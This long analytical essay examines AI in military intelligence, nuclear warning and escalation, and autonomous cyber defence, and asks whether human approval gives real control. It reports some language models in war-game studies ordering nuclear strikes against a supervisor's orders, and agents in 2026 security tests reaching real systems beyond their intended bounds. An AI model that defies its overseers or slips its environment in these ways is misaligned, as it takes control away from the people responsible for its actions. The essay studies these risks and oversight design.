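*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence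 report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

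Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. The AI-written report may have done as much damage as the chatbot's original answer, because its familiar format made a guess look like established intelligence. Hardwig held that a chain of people vouching for each other must end with someone who has the evidence. The officers who trusted this report relied on an analyst, who relied on a chatbot that had misread the evidence.

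People found the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, which counts in favour of human oversight. But one success can't show how often people catch such mistakes, because the ones they miss may never become public. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. A boarding takes time to prepare, commanders can call it off until the last moment, and an operation against a Chinese ship is likely to attract senior officials' attention. A building on a list of 1,000 targets gets much less attention, and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

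Adding reviewers may not help if they read only the finished report. Suppose three officers review an intelligence report, and each would catch half of all errors by checking the original evidence. If all three check it independently, one error in eight gets past them. If one checks the evidence and the other two read only the report, which looks normal, half of the errors get through. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence. Commanders could require someone other than the report's author to do the same before any aircraft takes off.

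### Lavender

In 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and another armed group. According to Keating's summary of the report, staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The magazine's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, also said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours.

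The army denied using AI to identify militants and said, as quoted by Chatham House, that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". But calling a system a tool doesn't show that analysts checked its suggestions properly. Outsiders would need records of how long the analysts took and how often they rejected a name to determine whether they did.

The 10 per cent figure probably means that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was wrongly identified, because the magazine described a check on a sample of those people. It is easy to misread as the error rate among everyone assessed, which would be far worse. If a system assessed a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, and misclassified 10 per cent of each group, it would correctly mark 27,000 militants and wrongly mark 97,000 civilians. Nearly four in five people on its list would be civilians.

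### What US rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Directive doesn't set a minimum time for review or require a person to approve each attack.

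This flexibility makes sense because a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. An officer who decides in advance when and where the gun may fire by itself can exercise more judgement than one who approves 1,000 targets without looking at the evidence. But "appropriate" is vague, and a commander under pressure could interpret it loosely. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

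The Directive applies to weapons, while Maven and the analyst's chatbot supply information. Separate Pentagon principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, and its staff to use appropriate judgement. But Schuler reports that CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of AI. A strategy announced in January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn.

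The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. AI could make this duty more demanding, because what is feasible depends partly on the tools available. If software can compare 1,000 buildings with recent images and public maps in a few minutes, a commander can no longer say there was no time to check.

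## Should AI have a say in nuclear warning and escalation?

Nuclear-armed states use satellites and radar to detect a missile attack early enough for their leaders to respond. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. A siren sounded at a command centre south of Moscow, and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

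### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives several reasons for Petrov's judgement. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a year of high tension, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and he knew it could raise false alarms. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they couldn't see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he also said the alert looked suspiciously strong. It had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks, and he doubted this was possible in those conditions.

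Radar operators also told him that they had registered no missiles. At first this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the ground radars only about 15. Forden and his co-authors think high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, where it looked like the glow of rocket exhaust.

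Petrov said he was "only 50/50" about his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He also told the BBC that his colleagues, who had only military training, would have raised the alarm.

The BBC reported that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher centres would have assessed it too. Soviet procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Until then, leaders would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible. Podvig's account is more convincing because it rests on how Soviet forces worked. If he is right, Petrov made a good decision,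 but a mistake by him would not necessarily have led to a launch.

### How likely is an attack when the alarm sounds?

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over 10 million days, we would expect 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

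The table shows how this figure changes with the danger of attack and the rate of false alarms.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm on 1 day in 150 | False alarm on 1 day in 100,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.015% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 99% | 99.99% |

Around 1980, the US system had false alarms on roughly one day in 150. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, although some of these errors may not have looked like an attack. A rate of one day in 100,000 would be far better, but by the rule of three, proving it by observation alone would take 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years.

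A 9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is about 90,000 times the normal risk, so it would be foolish to ignore the alarm. The warning threshold, F / (F + M), can also be used to decide whether to launch, but F (the harm from a false alarm) now means starting a nuclear war by mistake, while M (the harm from a miss) is only the extra harm from retaliating late instead of at once. If F is 99 times M, leaders should be at least 99 per cent sure before they launch.

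M is small for a country whose weapons can survive an attack. Podvig cites an assumption in one Soviet document that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union could therefore wait before launching. A country that expects to lose all its weapons or leaders in the first strike has a much larger M and more reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

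### Could a machine have reasoned as Petrov did?

Some of Petrov's reasoning is easy to turn into arithmetic. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 9 per cent, or odds of about 1 to 10. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds by 50, which makes them 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A program could do this calculation instantly and without the stress of a blaring siren.

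But somebody has to program the software to treat a small attack as suspicious. The Soviet software did nearly the opposite, changing its alert from "launch" to "missile strike" as the number of detections grew. Five detections would be strong evidence if they were independent, but these probably had a single cause, the angle of the sun.

An enemy could also exploit a fixed rule. An enemy who learned that the program discounted small attacks could begin with five missiles aimed at command centres. Petrov's assumption had the same weakness, but an enemy could not have known which officer would be on duty or what that officer believed.

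The chance of attack on that day is the hardest number to supply. If false alarms occur once in 100,000 days, an alarm means a 9 per cent chance of attack in quiet times, but 99 per cent in a crisis where the daily risk is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has a track record of estimating such risks, so the program's answer would depend heavily on a guess about politics.

People can also do much worse than Petrov. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Satellites and radars had detected nothing, but bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. One display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already. The alert ended after 33 minutes. A faulty 47-cent computer chip had been inserting the digit 2 into messages between command centres. Three days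 later the same fault returned, and crews started their engines again.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because the officers kept following their checklists even when they had good evidence that the display was wrong. Even a simple program that compared the display with the sensors could have helped them. There is a good case for an AI that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm and shows them to the officer on duty, which would give every shift some of the benefit of Petrov's scepticism. The AI should not be able to cancel the alarm, because nobody could measure how often it would cancel a real one.

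### From detecting a launch to ordering one

AI could do at least five jobs in a nuclear crisis: detect launches, combine data, model an opponent, recommend responses and authorise a launch.

The case for AI is strongest in detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a failed sensor. Engineers can check these abilities against data from real missile tests, space launches and years of days without launches. An unfamiliar problem could still mislead the AI, as sunlight on clouds misled the Soviet warning system in 1983. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields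 from another angle, which helps even against errors that nobody has anticipated.

Combining data can be very powerful for the same reason. If two independent sensors each gave a false alarm on one day in 100,000, both would do so on the same day only about once in 27 million years. But an AI could merge the readings into one confident assessment that hides a disagreement between the sensors. In 1980, officers could at least compare the faulty display with direct data from some of the sensors. They would have found it harder to check a fluent written report, like the one that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. An AI that combines data should therefore also show the separate readings.

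An AI model of a rival might help leaders anticipate how that rival would react to a threat or a troop movement. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) thinks AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but he would not let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Such modelling is safer in peacetime, when analysts have weeks to challenge the output.

Having an AI recommend a response is more dangerous because time is short. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and officers spend 15 of them checking the warning, a president may have only a few minutes left after the briefing, which is too little time to commission another analysis. If an AI gives her three options and waiting isn't one of them, she may never consider it. She would still make the final decision, but the advice would have largely determined it. Human staff can narrow a leader's options in the same way, and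 an AI could be required to include the case for waiting every time. That would be a good use for it if people write and test the requirement long before a crisis.

Letting AI authorise a launch removes the last chance for a person to notice a mistake. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic order for combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres. Only one centre put its unit on alert, because staff at the others realised the order was a mistake. Software that carried out orders without question would have put every unit on alert.

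### War games with language models

Researchers have had language models play countries in simulated crises to study how the models might advise leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which models ran eight invented countries. The models could negotiate, sign trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested tended to escalate at first. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which some nuclear strikes went against a supervisor's orders.

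In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

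In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind designed for battlefields. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme option. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made an opponent back off only 25 per cent of the time.

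GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The models were generally good at predicting each other, but GPT-5.2's opponents did not anticipate this change. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An AI that predicts an opponent well in ordinary times could fail in the same way during a real crisis, when time is limited.

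Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found models much less inclined to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

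The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because the games let hostility build up and gave the models something to win.

Neither experiment included human players, so they can't show that AI is more warlike than people. The best comparison is a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. Payne summarizes the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that they can be. The crisis had no nuclear options, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

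A game is also a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in real life. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins by using them. Several models refused to discuss a strike when asked directly, but all nine took part when a strike was a move in an academic game. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may or may not be more careful with a real one.

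The experiments are better evidence that the advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that game recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In their own experiment, they put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

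A president who asks a model once can't tell that it might give the opposite answer next time. Her staff could ask 100 times and report how the answers split. That would reveal the instability but not which answer was right. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often. These results apply to the versions tested, and companies have since released newer ones. Until somebody shows that the newer models give stable and sensible advice, leaders have no good reason to defer to them on escalation.

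### Could automation make nuclear threats more effective?

Nuclear powers struggle to threaten each other convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make such threats more believable. For example, Russia could invade Estonia and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. NATO could then no longer count on a Russian leader to back down.

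*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compared responses to automated and ordinary threats among British members of parliament and 800 members of the public. About half of the public sample read about an automated threat and half about an ordinary one. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. Among members of parliament, it raised support for backing down by nine points.

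The members of parliament did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, which is a problem for an argument that depends on belief. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates and backed down to be safe. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The researchers also told participants that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies without showing them the software, and they would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if the other side only thinks it might be true.

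A more serious objection is the risk to the country that makes the threat. If its system had a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of launching by mistake, keeping it switched on for 30 years would carry about a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The country could switch the system on only during a crisis, but then the sensors would be picking up unusual military activity and enemies would be trying to interfere with the system.

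The Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, would let surviving officers order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Podvig reports that in the 1980s planners discussed a fully automatic mode that would leave the decision to a machine. They would have told the enemy when they switched it on. The idea lacked support among the leadership, even though the government feared losing its leaders in a first strike, and the system never operated that way.

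Some American writers want the United States to build an automated retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand, so that no enemy could expect to escape retaliation. This is the best case for automation, because the system would act only after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that more secure retaliatory forces are the surest protection against automated threats. Such forces also deter a first strike, and a software fault cannot set them off.

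### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, although they admit that compliance might be impossible to check.

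The United States and China have since gone further on AI in general. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

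The new understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires a weaker human role in each. It uses the word "involved", which could describe an officer who clicks a button, whereas "control" in the 2024 statement implies that a person decides. But even the 2024 statement covers only the launch decision, so a president who had four minutes to approve an AI's recommendation, based on an AI's reading of the sensors, would technically comply with it.

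A promise not to launch on warning alone would do more to limit AI's influence, because leaders who wait for an attack to be confirmed have time to question the AI's assessment. Russia's stated policy has moved the other way. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" about a missile launch, and the 2024 version extends this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep enemies uncertain, and that Russia still has the Soviet Union's reasons for waiting. Outsiders could not easily verify a promise to wait either, but a country with weapons that can survive a first strike would have much less reason to break it.

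## Should AI defend computer networks without waiting for human approval?

Software already takes some defensive action on computer networks without human approval. An antivirus program that recognises a malicious file isolates it at once, and a mistake usually leaves someone without a document for an hour. AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, could also disconnect servers, suspend accounts and repair faulty code. Leaders whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike lose little by waiting for confirmation of an attack. By contrast, a company under cyberattack may lose its data while it waits, but a mistake by its own software could also shut the company down.

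### From alert to recovery

A defensive response usually has five steps. Isolating, patching and restoring can each stop a hospital or power plant from working.

| Step | What happens | Can people undo it? | What a mistake could do in a hospital or power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software flags unusual activity | There is nothing to undo | Nobody notices an attack |
| Judge | A person or program decides whether it is an attack | Yes, until someone acts on it | A real attack continues, or a needless response begins |
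| Isolate | The defender disconnects a machine, blocks traffic or suspends an account | Usually within minutes | Staff lose patient records, or operators lose readings from the plant |
| Patch | The defender installs corrected software | Usually, if the machine still starts | Equipment stops or behaves differently |
| Restore | The defender rebuilds systems from backups and reconnects them | Not if the backup overwrites newer data | Recent records vanish, or the intruder's changes return |

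Reconnecting a machine doesn't undo what happened while it was offline. If software wrongly disconnects a receptionist's laptop, she loses an hour's work, but if it disconnects the system that lists patients' allergies, a nurse may give someone the wrong drug before anyone reconnects it. Whether a defensive action is reversible therefore depends on what the machine is used for as well as on the command.

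Alerts are hard to judge because most are false when attacks are rare, as with nuclear warnings. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, and a detector catches the ten that belong to an attack but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest. It would raise about 1,010 alerts a day. Isolating a machine after each alert would cause constant disruption, and checking each one for five minutes would take about 84 hours of work a day. An AI that dismissed the obvious false alarms could help a great deal, even without the power to isolate machines.

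### Does human approval come too late?

The main argument for letting AI act alone is that attackers use AI too. Adkins, Evron and Schneier warn in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to patch a flaw after it becomes known. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues report in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that the first documented attack an AI carried out largely by itself took place in September 2025 and broke into several networks.

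The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long such an attack can take. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

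Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and its median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours.

These times are long enough for a person to intervene if somebody is on duty. If an alert came an hour into the fastest attack and an officer took 20 minutes to approve a response, almost four hours would remain. But an office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and reopens at 8 a.m. on Monday is empty for 62 hours, longer than either model's median. A large hospital could solve this by hiring night staff, but a small company may not be able to afford them. A median run cost $168, so someone could attack 1,000 companies for about $168,000, while each company would need its own person awake or a service to monitor its network.

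An intruder could also steal files long before gaining full control, so waiting 20 minutes is still risky. However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network had automated protection but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The times therefore don't show how quickly a model could get past defenders who were responding to the attack. But better tools or human help could make an attacker more effective than the models were in the test.

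The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, responded on 1 December with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as saying the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of recognised security standards. It expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027.

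The NCSC advised organisations to take systems off the internet where they can and to patch the rest within hours rather than days. The need to patch this quickly is a stronger reason for automation than the length of the attacks. A person can approve an emergency disconnection in 20 minutes, but few organisations have enough staff to test every patch by hand within hours of its release.

### What AI has done for defenders

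The best-documented test of AI patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and tried to fix them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

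| Measure | Result in the final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 real flaws from the final, 12 of them patched.

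Confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming a fix, because a program that no longer crashes may still be faulty. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two simpler AI coding agents and had two people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers found that 38 per cent of one agent's passing patches and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges. Both agents used a language model from early 2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a wrong patch can still pass a test that doesn't check for the right thing.

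In the contest, about 84 per cent of the winner's patches and 79 per cent of the runner-up's were correct. For two other teams the figures were only 32 and 23 per cent, largely because their systems produced bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks. Three of the seven systems, including those in second and third place, also stopped working before the 143-hour final ended. A system that defends a network unattended has to keep running, and staff need to know when it has stopped.

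These results support letting AI write patches more than letting it install them. The contest involved source code, which a programmer can review before releasing it. It did not test whether a system could safely change the software on a working hospital network.

AI now helps people find and fix flaws on a much larger scale. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than 1,000 such fixes in October. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports that a four-week British government pilot grew into a project on live government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

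AI's effect has been less evident in the number of attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 3 November, experts had still seen no matching increase in attackers' use of flaws. Horne nonetheless warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The December warning followed from AISI's test of what models can do, so it isn't evidence that attacks have already increased.

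The delay may mean that defenders are ahead, or that they haven't discovered the attacks yet. The number of patches is an incomplete measure of safety too, because a patch protects only the machines that have it. The NCSC says that even hackers linked to foreign governments often use flaws that victims have been slow to patch. For many organisations, installing existing patches is therefore more urgent than finding more flaws.

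### Why defenders have less freedom than attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why network defence is hard to hand to AI. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, and an automated system needs that kind of clear result to correct itself. A failed attempt may also do the attacker very little harm.

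A defender often can't tell whether an action worked. If a network is quiet after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack. Defenders also have to act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch might disable the connection that staff use to work from home, causing the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

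The wrong patches in DARPA's contest support Chismon's point that success is hard to measure. But the claim that a person must weigh each action is too strong, since antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files for decades without anyone approving each one. Chismon also proposes judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, which would make little sense if every action needed the same scrutiny.

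In its annual report in November, the NCSC said it expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage". They own the network, can put sensors on it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. This is compatible with the argument above, because using that advantage takes work. A hospital can test an agent on a copy of its network, but it has to pay for the copy and keep it up to date. Dotterrer and colleagues likewise note that one person can run an automated attack with little equipment, while automated defence requires testing and coordination across an organisation.

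Defensive agents trained in simulations are reportedly good at quick decisions, such as which machine to isolate, but perform poorly on unfamiliar networks. The network of a hospital that connects new software to 15-year-old scanners may be very different from the simulated ones.

Despite these doubts, Britain is building a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC wants the agents to find and defend weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention". The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon acknowledges that the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still unsolved, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it.

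### The CrowdStrike outage

Trusted security software can cause widespread harm without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The update was a routine file of detection settings, and no AI decided to send it. CrowdStrike's own analysis found that an ordinary checking program had approved it because of a bug. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the main software until others had tried them, but didn't realise that they were still letting CrowdStrike install these files without that delay.

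CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but those that had crashed could not start properly and receive a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Nearly all of the affected software was back online after about ten days.

The computers failed together because they ran the same software, and an AI defence that many organisations use could fail in the same way. Cyber Shield may reduce this risk by having different companies build the agents, but the agents will all run on a platform that the NCSC provides.

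An AI could instead write a separate patch for each organisation. A bad patch would harm only one of them, but no other organisation would have tried it first. Adkins and colleagues expect some customers to patch software made by other companies in this way, and ask who would be liable if a patch didn't work. A hospital that changed the software on a scanner without the manufacturer's approval might find that nobody would support the machine.

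### Bounded autonomy

An agent with bounded autonomy acts alone within limits people have set in advance, and asks a person before going beyond them. Baldoni (2026) argues in *Fighting AI with AI* that a defence must work at a speed comparable to the attack's, so governments should approve limited kinds of action beforehand, such as blocking connections, withdrawing access and isolating systems. Companies could take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, but entering another country's systems would need government authorisation.

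Chismon's five tests help to decide what belongs on the list. Disconnecting one office laptop is low-risk on all five, but disconnecting a hospital's records system affects every ward, and nobody can predict which patient will need a record in the next ten minutes. A hospital might adopt rules like these:

| Action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Disconnect an office laptop | Act alone and tell the staff on duty |
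| Suspend an office worker's account | Act alone, with a person reviewing it within the hour |
| Patch a public website | Test on a copy, then install in stages |
| Disconnect the patient records system | Ask a person first |
| Change software on a scanner or drug pump | Suggest the change only |

The agent's permissions should enforce these rules. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, which shows that agents don't always stay where their developers expect. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises guidance that the NCSC issued that August. The guidance tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and not to rely on the safety features built into the model. They should also confine the agent to a restricted environment, give each agent its own identity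 and have a way to shut it down. An agent that misreads an instruction to leave drug pumps alone still can't change them if its account has no access to them.

The number of actions an agent can take on its own also needs a limit. An attacker who couldn't break into a hospital's network might try to trick its defensive agent into disconnecting everything. If the agent can disconnect only 20 laptops an hour before calling someone, neither a trick nor a fault can shut down the whole network at once. But a real attack might spread to more than 20 machines in that hour, so the limit should depend on how quickly a person can respond.

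Staged rollout means installing an update on a few machines first and waiting before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for such files. An organisation can stage updates and still follow the NCSC's advice to patch within hours. It could patch 1 per cent of its machines, wait two hours, patch 10 per cent, wait another two hours and then patch the rest.

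But the first group has to include the unusual machines. If a patch breaks only one model of scanner and the first two groups contain only office computers, every scanner of that model will fail in the last stage. Hospitals could keep a spare scanner for testing patches, though it would be expensive. Where there is no spare, it may be safer to leave an old machine unpatched and cut off its internet access.

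Rollback, returning to the previous version, needs testing too. After the CrowdStrike outage, a sensible test is whether staff can restore a machine that won't start, without using the software that broke it. They also need recent backups and a way to work while they wait, such as paper records on each hospital ward.

An organisation also has to decide what the agent should do if it asks for approval and nobody answers. Suppose it asks to disconnect a server at 3 a.m. and gets no reply for 20 minutes. If the server handles payroll, the agent should probably go ahead, because staff can reconnect it in the morning. If the server runs the patient records system, the agent should probably leave it connected and keep calling people until someone answers.

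## Does keeping a human in charge provide a real check?

Suppose the agent does reach a manager about the patient records system. She wakes at 3 a.m., reads "Attack detected. Disconnect records?" on her phone and presses yes. Her approval doesn't check the agent's judgement, because she would have pressed yes even if the agent had been wrong.

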